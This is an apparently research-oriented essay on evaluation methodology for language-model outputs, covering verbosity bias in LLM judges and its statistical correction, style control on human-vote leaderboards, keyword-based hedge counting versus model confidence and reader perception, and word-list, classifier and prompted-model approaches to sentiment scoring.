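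Suppose elaborate answer A has an apparent quality of 3 and terse answer B has 2, so A wins 73% of the time. Let c be the amount that elaboration adds to A's apparent quality. If c is 0, A is better by one point. If c is 2, A's true quality is 1 and B is better by one point. Both values of c predict the same 73%, and the same result in every comparison with any other answer. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts and found that the data contained no information about c, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

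AlpacaEval avoids this problem because each model has hundreds of answers with different length gaps but only one strength term. The regression can therefore estimate φ, although φ may include some of the value of the content.

For individual answers, software still returns a value for c, because the researcher has to supply a prior assumption. The common assumption is that quality and length are unrelated. In simulations, the correction helped when their correlation was low and did harm once it passed a point between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. Real data show both outcomes:

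| Data | Role of length | Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, "Neighbor" pairs | Worse answers made to look attractive | Agreement with human labels | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| SummEval | Human raters score longer summaries higher | Share of best summaries found | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar | GPT-4's reference ranking rewards detail | Share of best answers found | 0.58 | 0.52 |

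The LLMBar result is a more favourable test than the other two because the researchers used human labels to fit that correction.

Xu and colleagues suggest two solutions. The first is to collect a few trusted comparisons and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, no correction wrongly passed this check in 6,000 trials, but the trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true error rate could be as high as 6%. Only 34% of the corrections that would have helped passed with ten comparisons, and 59% passed with 40.

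The other solution is to write a terse and an elaborate version of the same content and have the judge compare them. Both versions have the same θ, so it cancels, and the result depends only on c and on which answer comes first. If the judge picks the elaborate version 73% of the time, and order makes no difference, c is about 1. This method is cleaner when the researcher controls how the answers are written, but it can't help with answers that other people have already written.

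### Testing a judge with padded and truncated answers

A similar idea gives a quick test of any judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used two kinds of answer pairs. In 50 padding pairs, a model expanded a short answer without adding new facts, so a fair judge should call a tie. In 25 truncation pairs, Soumik cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length, so a fair judge should choose the full one.

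The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer text minus the share in which it chose the shorter. It is +1 for a judge that always picks the longer text and 0 for one with no preference. The last column gives the score under a longer prompt, meant to reduce bias, that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on several criteria. Soumik ran this prompt on each pair in both orders.

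| Judge | Padding score | Complete answer preferred to truncated | Padding score, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.14 |

The truncation column alone is weak evidence that a judge recognises completeness, because a judge that always picked the longer text would score 100%. Together the columns suggest that Claude and GPT-4o recognised completeness without rewarding padding, at least under the short prompt. The longer prompt gave both a positive bias score, even though it raised Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%. A prompt that improves a judge overall can therefore make this bias worse.

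With 50 pairs, the standard error of a padding score can be as large as 0.14, so Claude's −0.12 is easily consistent with a true score of zero, and Gemini Flash's +0.24 is borderline. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored those pairs by actual length, but they don't test padding. The judges ran between April and June 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the models people use now.

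Anyone using a judge can build a better version for their own task:

1. Collect at least 200 questions of the kind the judge will see, with a good answer to each. This brings the largest possible standard error down to 0.07.
2. Write a padded version of each answer that is two or three times as long, and keep the formatting the same.
3. Check with a script that every padded version is longer, and have a person read a sample for new facts or errors.
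4. Write a truncated version of each complete answer by cutting it at the end of a sentence. For a harder test, remove one necessary point from the middle, so that an abrupt ending doesn't give the cut away.
5. Run every pair in both orders, allow ties, and use the exact judge version and prompt planned for the real study.

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time, but marked answers down for obvious filler. A test that padded answers only with filler would have missed this bias, so it helps to test both elaboration and filler.

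The choice of test may also explain why studies disagree about verbosity bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench and suggests that the problem has faded over two generations of models. GPT-4o-mini had the highest score, 0.010, yet it always chose the elaborate answer in Xu and colleagues' test. The paper warns against generalising beyond its single scoring prompt and its one way of measuring length differences.

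There is better evidence that stronger judges have less of this bias. Xu and colleagues tested fifteen judges on answers designed so that quality was unrelated to elaboration, and measured what share of the five best answers each judge found. Correcting for elaboration raised that share by 0.20 to 0.32 for five cheaper judges, including Llama 3.1 8B, whose share rose from 0.50 to 0.82. Most of the more capable judges, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found all five without correction. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred terse answers, the correction lowered the share from 0.93 to 0.87. For large-scale work, researchers are most likely to use the cheaper judges.

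### Style control in rankings based on human votes

Leaderboards built on human votes use a related correction. In August 2024, LMSYS, the group then behind Chatbot Arena, introduced "style control". *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes it as a Bradley–Terry model with extra terms for differences in token count and in the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. The model divides the length difference by the combined length of the two answers, so a 20-token difference becomes 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

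Length had by far the largest effect of these features. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li and colleagues acknowledge that quality may explain part of the length effect, since an answer that shows its reasoning is longer and may also be more accurate. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the controls to emoji and to how positive or negative an answer sounds.

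Scale AI's leaderboard controls for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load. Its report gives the rankings under different controls as of September 2025. Models can share a rank when their scores are too close to separate.

| Model | No style control | Length only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
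| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

The controls change which model ranks first. Formatting also affects the ranking, and o3, which often returned plain text, rises from ninth to fifth when Scale AI controls for formatting alone. This control may matter even more when models judge the answers than when people do. In Soumik's study, two people chose the formatted version of an answer over plain prose 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judge models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before a model compares them.

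Voters favoured slower answers, perhaps because a wait suggests careful thought. Controlling for loading time alone moves the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second place to seventh. But that reasoning takes time and improves answers to harder questions, so controlling for loading time can penalise a model for the work that made its answers better.

A control that suits one kind of question may not suit another. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in August 2025 Arena, as the site is now called, made the uncorrected ranking the default for models that search the web, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it added controls to several leaderboards for two other biases found in votes from a new type of comparison. One favoured the answer on the left, and the other favoured models from the company whose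 model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so readers can see how much a model's place depends on the correction.

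## Counting hedges

A script can count hedges as easily as words, and researchers use the count as a proxy for three different constructs. Suppose someone asks a model where a painter was born, and it answers, "It was probably Lyon." The stance of the text is the commitment its words express, which here is that Lyon is likely but not certain. The model's internal confidence is how sure the model is of the answer, which researchers often estimate by repeating the question many times and counting how often the model names Lyon. The perceived certainty is the probability a reader infers from the word "probably".

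The model might name Lyon in 95 of 100 runs while readers put the chance at 65%. The hedge count is one either way, so testing the count against one of these constructs provides little evidence about the other two.

### Building the count

For a study of moral advice, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They retold each story in several ways to see whether the verdict changed. To find out whether the models also sounded more or less sure, they counted these hedges and boosters in the explanations:

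| Hedges | Boosters |
|---|---|
| words beginning with "seem" or "appear" | clearly, obviously |
| might, could, may | definitely, certainly |
| perhaps, possibly, maybe, probably, likely | undoubtedly, unquestionably |
| unclear, uncertain | absolutely |

The script ignores capital letters and matches whole words, so the "may" in "maybe" doesn't count as a second hedge. It also skips any match that has a negation ("not", "no", "n't", "never", "neither" or "nor") among the three tokens before it. The score is

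net stance = (boosters − hedges) / words × 100

This invented explanation has 26 words: "You are clearly upset, and your sister probably meant well. It is not clearly her fault, although she could have called, and it seems she forgot." The first "clearly" is a booster, and the script skips the second because "not" comes just before it. The hedges are "probably", "could" and "seems", so the score is (1 − 3) / 26 × 100, or −7.7. But "she could have called" is a reproach and expresses no doubt. If "could" were not counted as a hedge, the score would be −3.8.

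The negation rule can drop real hedges and keep negated boosters. In "She did not call and probably forgot", the script drops the hedge "probably" because "not" is three tokens before it. In "I never said that she was definitely wrong", it keeps the booster "definitely" because "never" is five tokens before it. The pattern for "appear" also matches "appearance", which could add false hedges to the count in a dilemma about someone's looks.

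Van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, but they read 200 randomly chosen uses and found that none expressed uncertainty. About two-thirds were assertions, such as "Your reaction is reasonable." These words appeared up to 0.43 times per 100 words, while the largest change in net stance in the study was 0.082 per 100 words. If the words had been counted as hedges, a small difference in how often the models used them could have hidden the effect or created a false one.

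That largest change came from retelling the story in the third person, which made the explanations sound more confident. The explanations averaged about 91 words, so a change of 0.082 means roughly one extra booster, or one fewer hedge, in every 13 explanations. Averaging over thousands of texts can detect a difference this small, but a reader can learn almost nothing about a single explanation from its score. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left out explanations of fewer than 20 words, in which one word moves the score by more than five points.

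### Negativity and certainty in four speakers

A word list can give consistent results and still misclassify the stance of a text. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) tested this on human speech, using 85 YouTube interviews with the investors Ray Dalio and Cathie Wood, the economist Kenneth Rogoff and the geopolitical analyst Peter Zeihan. The results don't show how models hedge, but they are relevant to the counting method, which is the same for any text.

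Chen asked whether these speakers sounded more or less certain when they were pessimistic. For each month, Chen counted negative words such as "crisis" and "debt", emphatic words such as "always", "never" and "certain", and hedges. A language model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, then labelled each of the 32,625 sentences as positive, negative or neutral, and also as emphatic, hedged or neutral. The table gives the correlations across months.

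| Speaker | Months | Negative and emphatic, keywords | Negative and emphatic, model | Negative and hedged, keywords | Negative and hedged, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalio | 21 | 0.851 | 0.206 | 0.868 | 0.296 |
| Wood | 14 | 0.725 | −0.514 | 0.797 | 0.679 |
| Rogoff | 10 | 0.917 | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.875 |
| Zeihan | 12 | 0.932 | −0.223 | 0.883 | 0.722 |

All four speakers sounded more certain in their more negative months, according to the keyword scores. With the model's labels, negative language had a statistically significant correlation with hedged language for three of the four speakers and with emphatic language for none. Chen concludes that keyword counts can invert a speaker's real stance. That goes too far, because the keyword scores also showed negativity rising with hedging, and the two methods gave almost exactly the same figure for Rogoff.

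Chen then looked at 547 of Dalio's sentences that contained an emphatic keyword. The model labelled 135 of them as hedged and 88 as neutral, so its labels differed from the keyword list's on 223, or 41%. Some of the differences are easy to understand. Dalio says he can be "never absolutely totally confident", and the list counts "never" and "absolutely" as signs of certainty. It also counts the "certain" in "a certain body", the "clear" in "sort of clear" and the "everything" in "almost everything".

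Chen attributes these errors to keyword counting in general, but the errors depend heavily on which words are listed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's list includes "certainly" and "clearly" but omits "certain", "clear", "never" and "everything". Their negation rule would also skip the "absolutely" in Dalio's phrase. Their script would find no boosters in any of the five passages Chen prints as examples. Chen's list of hedges has a similar weakness because it includes "risk", which investors talk about whether or not they are in doubt.

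Nobody labelled the sentences by hand, so the 223 cases are disagreements between two instruments, and the model may be wrong in some of them. As a check, Chen had GPT-5.4 label ten random samples of 100 sentences and found that the average correlations were similar for both models. Similar averages don't show that the two models labelled particular sentences the same way, or that a person would agree with either.

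The check also complicates Chen's conclusion. Within these samples, negative sentences were no more likely than others to be hedged (the correlation was about 0.01 for both models) and slightly more likely to be emphatic (0.18 for one model and 0.12 for the other). Rogoff may well hedge more in months when he is more pessimistic, but the monthly figures don't show that he hedges the pessimistic claims themselves.

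### A correlation from the number of videos

The keyword correlations may have a simpler cause. Chen adjusts the counts for the length of the interviews with this formula:

score = matches in the month × 30,000 × videos in the month / characters in the month

To get a score for a typical interview of 30,000 characters, Chen divides the number of matches by the average length of the month's videos. But the number of matches is a total for all of those videos, so the result is the true rate multiplied by the number of videos.

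Suppose a speaker always uses 10 negative and 4 emphatic words per 30,000 characters, and every video is 30,000 characters long:

| Videos in the month | Characters | Negative matches | Emphatic matches | Negative score | Emphatic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 150,000 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |

The speaker's style is identical in both months, but the scores go from (10, 4) to (50, 20). A month with three videos would score (30, 12), which is on the same line. The correlation is exactly 1 however many months the researcher adds, and it is entirely due to the number of videos.

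The formula can even reverse a real relationship. In the next example, the speaker uses fewer emphatic words whenever the negative words increase, so the true rates have a correlation of −1:

| Videos | True negative rate | True emphatic rate | Negative score | Emphatic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| 4 | 11 | 3 | 44 | 12 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 45 | 25 |

The correlation between the scores is 0.81.

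This follows from the printed formula, but Chen has not yet released the code, which may calculate the scores differently. If the code follows the formula, the number of videos per month could have had a large effect on Dalio's results, because his 35 interviews are spread unevenly over 21 months, with five in January 2026. Wood's results are less susceptible, because at least 11 of her 14 months have only one video, but one month with many videos can still dominate a correlation based on 14 points.

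The results fit this explanation. More videos would raise every score at once, so negative words would rise with both hedges and emphatic words, as they did for all four speakers. The choice of word list would also make little difference. Chen repeated the analysis with two established lists, one from the text-analysis program LIWC-22 and one from the linguist Ken Hyland, and got correlations between 0.63 and 0.97. Chen takes this as evidence against keyword counting itself, but all three lists would share any error in the formula used to score them.

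Chen analyzed the model's labels as shares of each month's sentences, which do not depend on the number of videos. The result fell from 0.851 with keywords to 0.206 with the model, but Chen had changed both how certainty was identified and how length was adjusted for, so the drop cannot be attributed to either change alone.

Chen could easily check whether the problem is the keywords or the formula by recalculating the keyword scores as matches per 30,000 characters, without the number of videos, and correlating them again. The problem would be the keywords if Dalio's correlation stayed near 0.85, and the formula if it fell to about 0.2. Chen could also correlate the negative words with a word unrelated to stance, such as "and". A strong correlation there would be a clear sign of a problem with the formula.

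### Hedges that express something other than doubt

Even a hedge that a script identifies correctly may not express uncertainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that people hedge to be polite, especially to a boss or a teacher, and to avoid blame if they turn out to be wrong. They also hedge more when the consequences are serious, as with financial decisions.

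Models learn from such text, and their hedging also varies with the social situation. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different role-plays. In a neutral setting, most models expressed their confidence either in words or in numbers, or not at all. When a model played a citizen answering a monarch, it almost always said how sure it was, often in both words and numbers. The hedges and boosters also matched the correctness of the answers much better in some role-plays than in others.

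*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) draws another distinction, between genuine markers of uncertainty and "performed hesitancy". A genuine marker limits a claim or indicates the evidence for it, as in "some studies suggest". Performed hesitancy sounds cautious but doesn't identify what is uncertain or why. Bakhshi compared essays by human experts, human non-experts and four language models, with 75 essays in each group.

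| Markers per sentence | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Total | 0.340 | 0.240 | 0.356 |

If both kinds were counted together, experts and models would appear to hedge about equally often, although the models' essays have twice as much performed hesitancy. A language model did the labelling, and Bakhshi did not formally check its reliability against human coders. The models' prompt also included an instruction to engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks this probably reduced their performed hesitancy, but it could just as easily have increased it.

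### Markers and the model's internal confidence

A model could use hedges differently from people and still use them consistently. If it wrote "perhaps" only when its confidence was 90%, a researcher who knew this could record each "perhaps" as 0.9. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions to see whether they are this consistent.

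One study estimated the internal confidence of each sentence by having the model answer the question again several times. A judge model then checked which of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If two of ten contradict "It was probably Lyon", the confidence is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. The average over all sentences with "probably" in one dataset is the "marker internal confidence" of "probably" for that model and dataset. Sentences with no hedge are a separate category.

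A marker such as "probably" might have an average confidence of 0.80 on trivia questions. Liu and Cohan used such averages to predict the confidence of new sentences, first from the same dataset and then from others. They also ranked the markers by confidence in each dataset and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning the same order in every dataset.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Agreement of rankings | Agreement without unhedged sentences |
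|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The error was larger on other datasets for all 13 models. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a confidence of 0.80 learned from one set of questions would typically be off by about a quarter of the scale on another. Larger models in a family usually did better, but GPT-5 did worse than the smaller GPT-5 Mini, whose error was 0.19.

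The high agreement between rankings comes mostly from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, agreement dropped sharply for four of the five models in the table. Whether a sentence has a hedge therefore seems more informative than which hedge it has, and a researcher who gives "perhaps" more weight than "probably" may be adding noise.

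The markers also differed little in confidence. In GPT-5's answers, the standard deviation between markers was on average 16% of their mean. If the mean was 0.8, that is about 0.13, only slightly more than the typical error on the same dataset. A small error can therefore be misleading, because predicting the overall average for every sentence might do nearly as well. Telling four of the models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty made the differences between markers even smaller.

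A marker's meaning also depended on how hard the questions were. For eight of the 13 models, a marker's internal confidence correlated at 0.6 or more with the model's accuracy on the dataset. "Probably" tends to go with more confidence on easy questions than on hard ones, so a difference in hedge rates between an easy subject and a hard one partly reflects differences in what the words mean.

These results come from short answers to a prompt that allowed at most one marker per sentence. Repeated sampling is also only one possible baseline; token probabilities are another, but they have their own problems.

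Some models hedge too rarely for a count to work. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from extracts. It was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its answers. Training may be part of the reason. Ulmer and colleagues describe research in which reward models, which score a model's answers during training, gave hedged statements lower scores than plain ones.

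### What readers take from a hedge

Perceived certainty has the most direct baseline, since a researcher can ask readers what they understood. In the research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Readers also gave "possible" a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, even if the two conditions were equally common.

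In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked readers for a probability range instead of a single number. GPT-5 mini answered the same 20 questions in seven languages at four levels of confidence, producing 560 answers. Seven to ten native speakers per language gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to each answer.

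| Language | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Chinese | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Hindi | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| English | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| French | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| German | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Japanese | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The languages differed most at the extremes of confidence. Italian and Hindi speakers assigned higher probabilities to the least confident answers than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers assigned lower probabilities to the most confident answers. A researcher who translates an English list of hedges and keeps the English probabilities would miss these differences.

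Part of the difference may come from the wording, because GPT-5 mini may have written stronger hedges in one language than in another, and native speakers did not check the answers in every language beforehand. Screening the readers could have reduced the difference. Terranova and colleagues dropped anyone who set the lower bound for a very confident answer under 40%, or the upper bound for a very doubtful one over 60%. This removed three of the ten Hindi readers, some of whom may have understood the phrases differently.

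It is hard to tell from Terranova and colleagues' study how many hedges a word list would miss. They found a term from Hyland's list of hedges in 67.5% of the English answers. But a quarter of the answers were supposed to sound highly confident and may not have needed a hedge, so the remaining 32.5% can't all be counted as misses.

### Predicting readers' ratings

Asking people to rate every answer is expensive. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 human ratings of hedged answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and trained a small model, which they call a mapper, to predict the average rating. The mapper's typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when asked directly for a rating.

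The test was easier than it sounds because Tao and colleagues kept only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, those close to the average for the level of confidence each answer was meant to express. They wanted to remove careless workers, but the filter also removed honest disagreement, and the mapper learned from ratings filtered the same way. As they acknowledge, one reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% and another 70%.

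They then used the mapper to test whether correct answers would sound more certain to a reader than wrong ones. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models answered short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, with and without an instruction to hedge when unsure.

| Model | No instruction | Told to hedge when unsure |
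|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Without the instruction, readers could not tell from the wording of GPT-5's answers which ones were wrong. The instruction helped Claude Sonnet 4 a great deal and GPT-5 very little. Some of the improvement may come from refusals rather than hedges. Tao and colleagues scored a refusal as zero confidence, so a model also scores better if it refuses more of the questions it would get wrong.

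Training can also strengthen the connection between a model's hedging and its uncertainty. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on sentences whose hedging matched how much its repeated answers varied. On a different set of questions, the model's score rose from 0.50 to 0.73 without any instruction to hedge. How well a hedging word signals uncertainty can therefore differ between versions of the same model.

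Terranova and colleagues compared the certainty readers would perceive in hedges with other measures of confidence, using 23 versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped answers by confidence and measured the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities had the smallest gap, followed by repeated sampling, hedges and percentages the models stated. Some hedged answers implied a confidence below 25%, although a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

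The order changed when a few of the models had to answer without a list of options. Hedges then came slightly closer to the models' real accuracy than the average token probability did, but both gaps were large, at 0.49 and 0.54. Across methods, calibration was significantly better in English than in every other language except French.

Liu and Cohan also compared internal confidence with an estimate of how decisive people would find each marker. In the models they show, the gap was largest for markers that accompanied high internal confidence. When a model's repeated answers nearly always agree, a large gap can only mean that the wording understates the model's internal confidence.

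### Choosing a word list, a classifier or readers

A word list is good enough for comparing how often one model hedges on the same task under different conditions, as in the moral dilemmas. The researcher should divide total matches by total words and read a sample of uses of every common word on the list. If the texts are long or numerous, occasional miscounts matter little, provided they are equally common in each condition.

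To measure what a speaker is certain about, researchers need a classifier that processes whole sentences. A hedge count for a month or a whole answer cannot show whether the hedges apply to the negative claims or to other ones. The classifier needs human labels for a sample of sentences, which should include some without any keyword. Chen reviewed only those of Dalio's sentences that contained an emphatic keyword, so the review could not find missed cases such as "I am convinced this will happen", which contains no booster from either Chen's list or van Nuenen and Sachdeva's.

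Repeated sampling measures a model's internal confidence better than any way of counting hedges. A researcher who can't do this for every question could do it for a few hundred and check how much confidence differs between hedged and unhedged answers. If the difference is large, the presence of a hedge can serve as a rough proxy for confidence for that model, prompt and kind of question, but the researcher would need to repeat the check for each new dataset.

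Claims about how certain an answer sounds need ratings from readers, in the language and setting where people will read it. A model trained on those ratings can then estimate how certain similar answers sound. Tao and colleagues collected ratings of short factual answers, so a hospital that wants to know how patients understand "possible" in a test result would have to ask patients.

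## Scoring sentiment

Researchers score sentiment with a word list, a trained classifier or a prompted language model.

### One sentence scored three ways

An imaginary annual report contains this sentence: "After a loss last year, the company is profitable again because it has lower costs and a lower tax liability." The sentence has 20 words and is good news.

A word-list score depends on which list the researcher uses. Finance researchers long relied on a Harvard list of negative words, made for psychology and sociology. Six of the sentence's 20 words are on it ("loss", "lower" twice, "costs", "tax" and "liability"), so 30% of the text counts as negative. Loughran and McDonald (2011) published word lists for finance in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* On those, "loss" is negative and "profitable" is positive, so the score is (1 − 1) / 20, or 0, which is closer but still doesn't reflect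 the good news in the sentence.

A trained classifier learns from sentences that people have labelled. Researchers often start with BERT, a small language model from Google, and fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on the labelled sentences. The classifier returns a probability for each label. For this sentence it might give 0.92 for positive, 0.05 for neutral and 0.03 for negative. Subtracting the negative probability from the positive one gives a single score of 0.92 − 0.03 = 0.89.

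A prompted language model can score sentiment without being trained on labelled sentences. A researcher could ask it to rate how good a news item is for shareholders, from −1 to 1, and it might return 0.6. It might return a negative number if the researcher asked how good the same item is for the tax office.

The last two scores are invented, but they illustrate a real difference in what such scores measure. The classifier's 0.89 mostly reflects how likely the label "positive" is, while the language model's 0.6 is a rating of how positive the news is. A classifier can therefore give a mildly positive sentence a score near 1.

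### Why "liability" is not negative in finance

Loughran and McDonald counted the words from the Harvard negative list in 50,115 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008. Words that are not usually negative in finance made up 73.8% of the count. For example, "liability" is an ordinary accounting term, and "vice" is usually part of "vice-president". "Tax", "costs" and "capital" contributed 13%.

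Words like these appear in nearly every report, so they mostly add noise, which makes real relationships look weaker. Words that belong to one industry are more dangerous because they can create false relationships. In Coeur d'Alene Mines' 1999 report, "mine" accounted for more than a quarter of all the negative words. If mining shares then fell because of metal prices, the score would seem to have predicted the fall.

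The finance list has 2,337 negative words but only 353 positive ones, because companies often use positive words to report bad news, as in "did not benefit". The script therefore ignores negated positive words, using a three-word rule like the one van Nuenen and Sachdeva apply to hedges and boosters. It still counts negated negative words, because annual reports rarely contain phrases like "not downgraded". Chatbots may well write phrases like "there is no sign of fraud", so anyone applying the list to model text should check how often negative words are negated.

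Loughran and McDonald also tried giving common words less weight:

weight = (1 + ln c) / (1 + ln a) × ln(N / d)

Here c is how often the word appears in the report, a adjusts for the report's length, N is the number of reports, and d is the number that contain the word. "Loss" appears about 36 times per report on average, and in more than 90% of reports. Since a is the same for every word in a report, it can be left out when comparing words. Without it, 36 uses of "loss" have a weight of at most 4.58 × 0.105, or 0.48. A single use of a word found in only ten reports has a weight of 8.5, about 18 times as much.

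With this weighting, the Harvard and finance lists gave similar results, because words such as "tax" received almost no weight. But a few rare words can then determine a report's score, so researchers should check which words produce the highest scores.

The word lists in the program Diction have the same problem as the Harvard list. In *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis* (2015), Loughran and McDonald estimate that 83% of the optimistic words Diction finds in annual reports are probably misclassified. "Not" and "no" make up more than 45% of its pessimistic count.

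Another approach is to select the words using share price movements. In *The colour of finance words*, García, Hu and Rohrer (2022) built lists this way that predicted price movements better than Loughran and McDonald's. Such a list contains the words that move prices, which may not be the ones a reader would call positive or negative.

### How the three methods compare

Mousavi, Kitchens and colleagues, in *From Lexicons to Large Language Models*, tested all three methods on psychological constructs. The study, in the journal *Information Systems Research*, used these data:

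- **Resilience:** tweets by American governors, labelled for whether they were about adapting to hardship or recovering from it.
- **Empathy:** sentences from the earnings calls of S&P 500 companies.
- **Polarity:** positive and negative sentences from financial news and press releases.

The table gives the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would get 0.5. The researchers trained the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, from scratch.

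| Method | Resilience | Empathy | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list (the better of two for empathy) | 0.716 | 0.671 | 0.716 |
| LSTM | 0.871 | 0.806 | 0.903 |
| Fine-tuned BERT-type model | 0.986 | 0.922 | 0.999 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.797 | 0.842 | 0.965 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.949 | 0.944 | above 0.999 |

Word lists were clearly the weakest method, but the results are too close to show whether GPT-4o or the fine-tuned models did better. Only 12 of the 727 sentences in the empathy test were empathetic. If GPT-4o had ranked one of those 12 below an additional quarter of the unempathetic sentences, it would have lost its lead.

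Both scores are also the best of several attempts. On empathy, GPT-4o scored between 0.897 and 0.944 across five prompting strategies, and eight fine-tuned models scored between 0.69 and 0.92. A researcher who tries only one prompt or one model may get lower scores than those in the table.

The polarity test was easier than most real tasks. Mousavi and colleagues removed the neutral sentences, about 60% of the original data, because the finance word list detects only positive and negative language. The near-perfect scores therefore show that the models can distinguish good news from bad, but not whether they can distinguish either from a routine statement. The labels were also public before the language models were trained, so the models may have seen them, although a newer dataset gave similar results.

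GPT-4o's accuracy was the most consistent across typical and unusual texts. For resilience, its score varied by 3% of its mean across four groups of texts, compared with 9% for the fine-tuned model. Its errors are therefore less likely to distort comparisons between companies that write differently.

The researchers also compared how often each method gave a positive label, such as "high trust", to patients of different sexes and races. GPT-4o's rates differed least between groups. This is evidence of accuracy only if the groups actually have similar levels of trust, anxiety and the other traits measured.

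### Sentiment and regard

In a bias audit, researchers often have a model write about different groups of people and compare the sentiment of the texts. But a sad sentence can portray someone favorably, so Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, proposed measuring regard, which is whether a text makes the person or group look good. For example, "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone," where XYZ stands for the person, has negative sentiment but positive regard. The reverse is true of "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy."

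People labeled 302 sentences, written by two early language models, for sentiment and regard. The two sets of labels correlated at 0.95 in sentences about how people were seen, but only 0.70 in sentences about their jobs. Sentences about jobs tend to have neutral wording even when the job has a bad reputation. Sentiment scores from VADER, a word list with extra rules for context, correlated less closely with the regard labels, at 0.69 for sentences about how people were seen and 0.54 for sentences about jobs.

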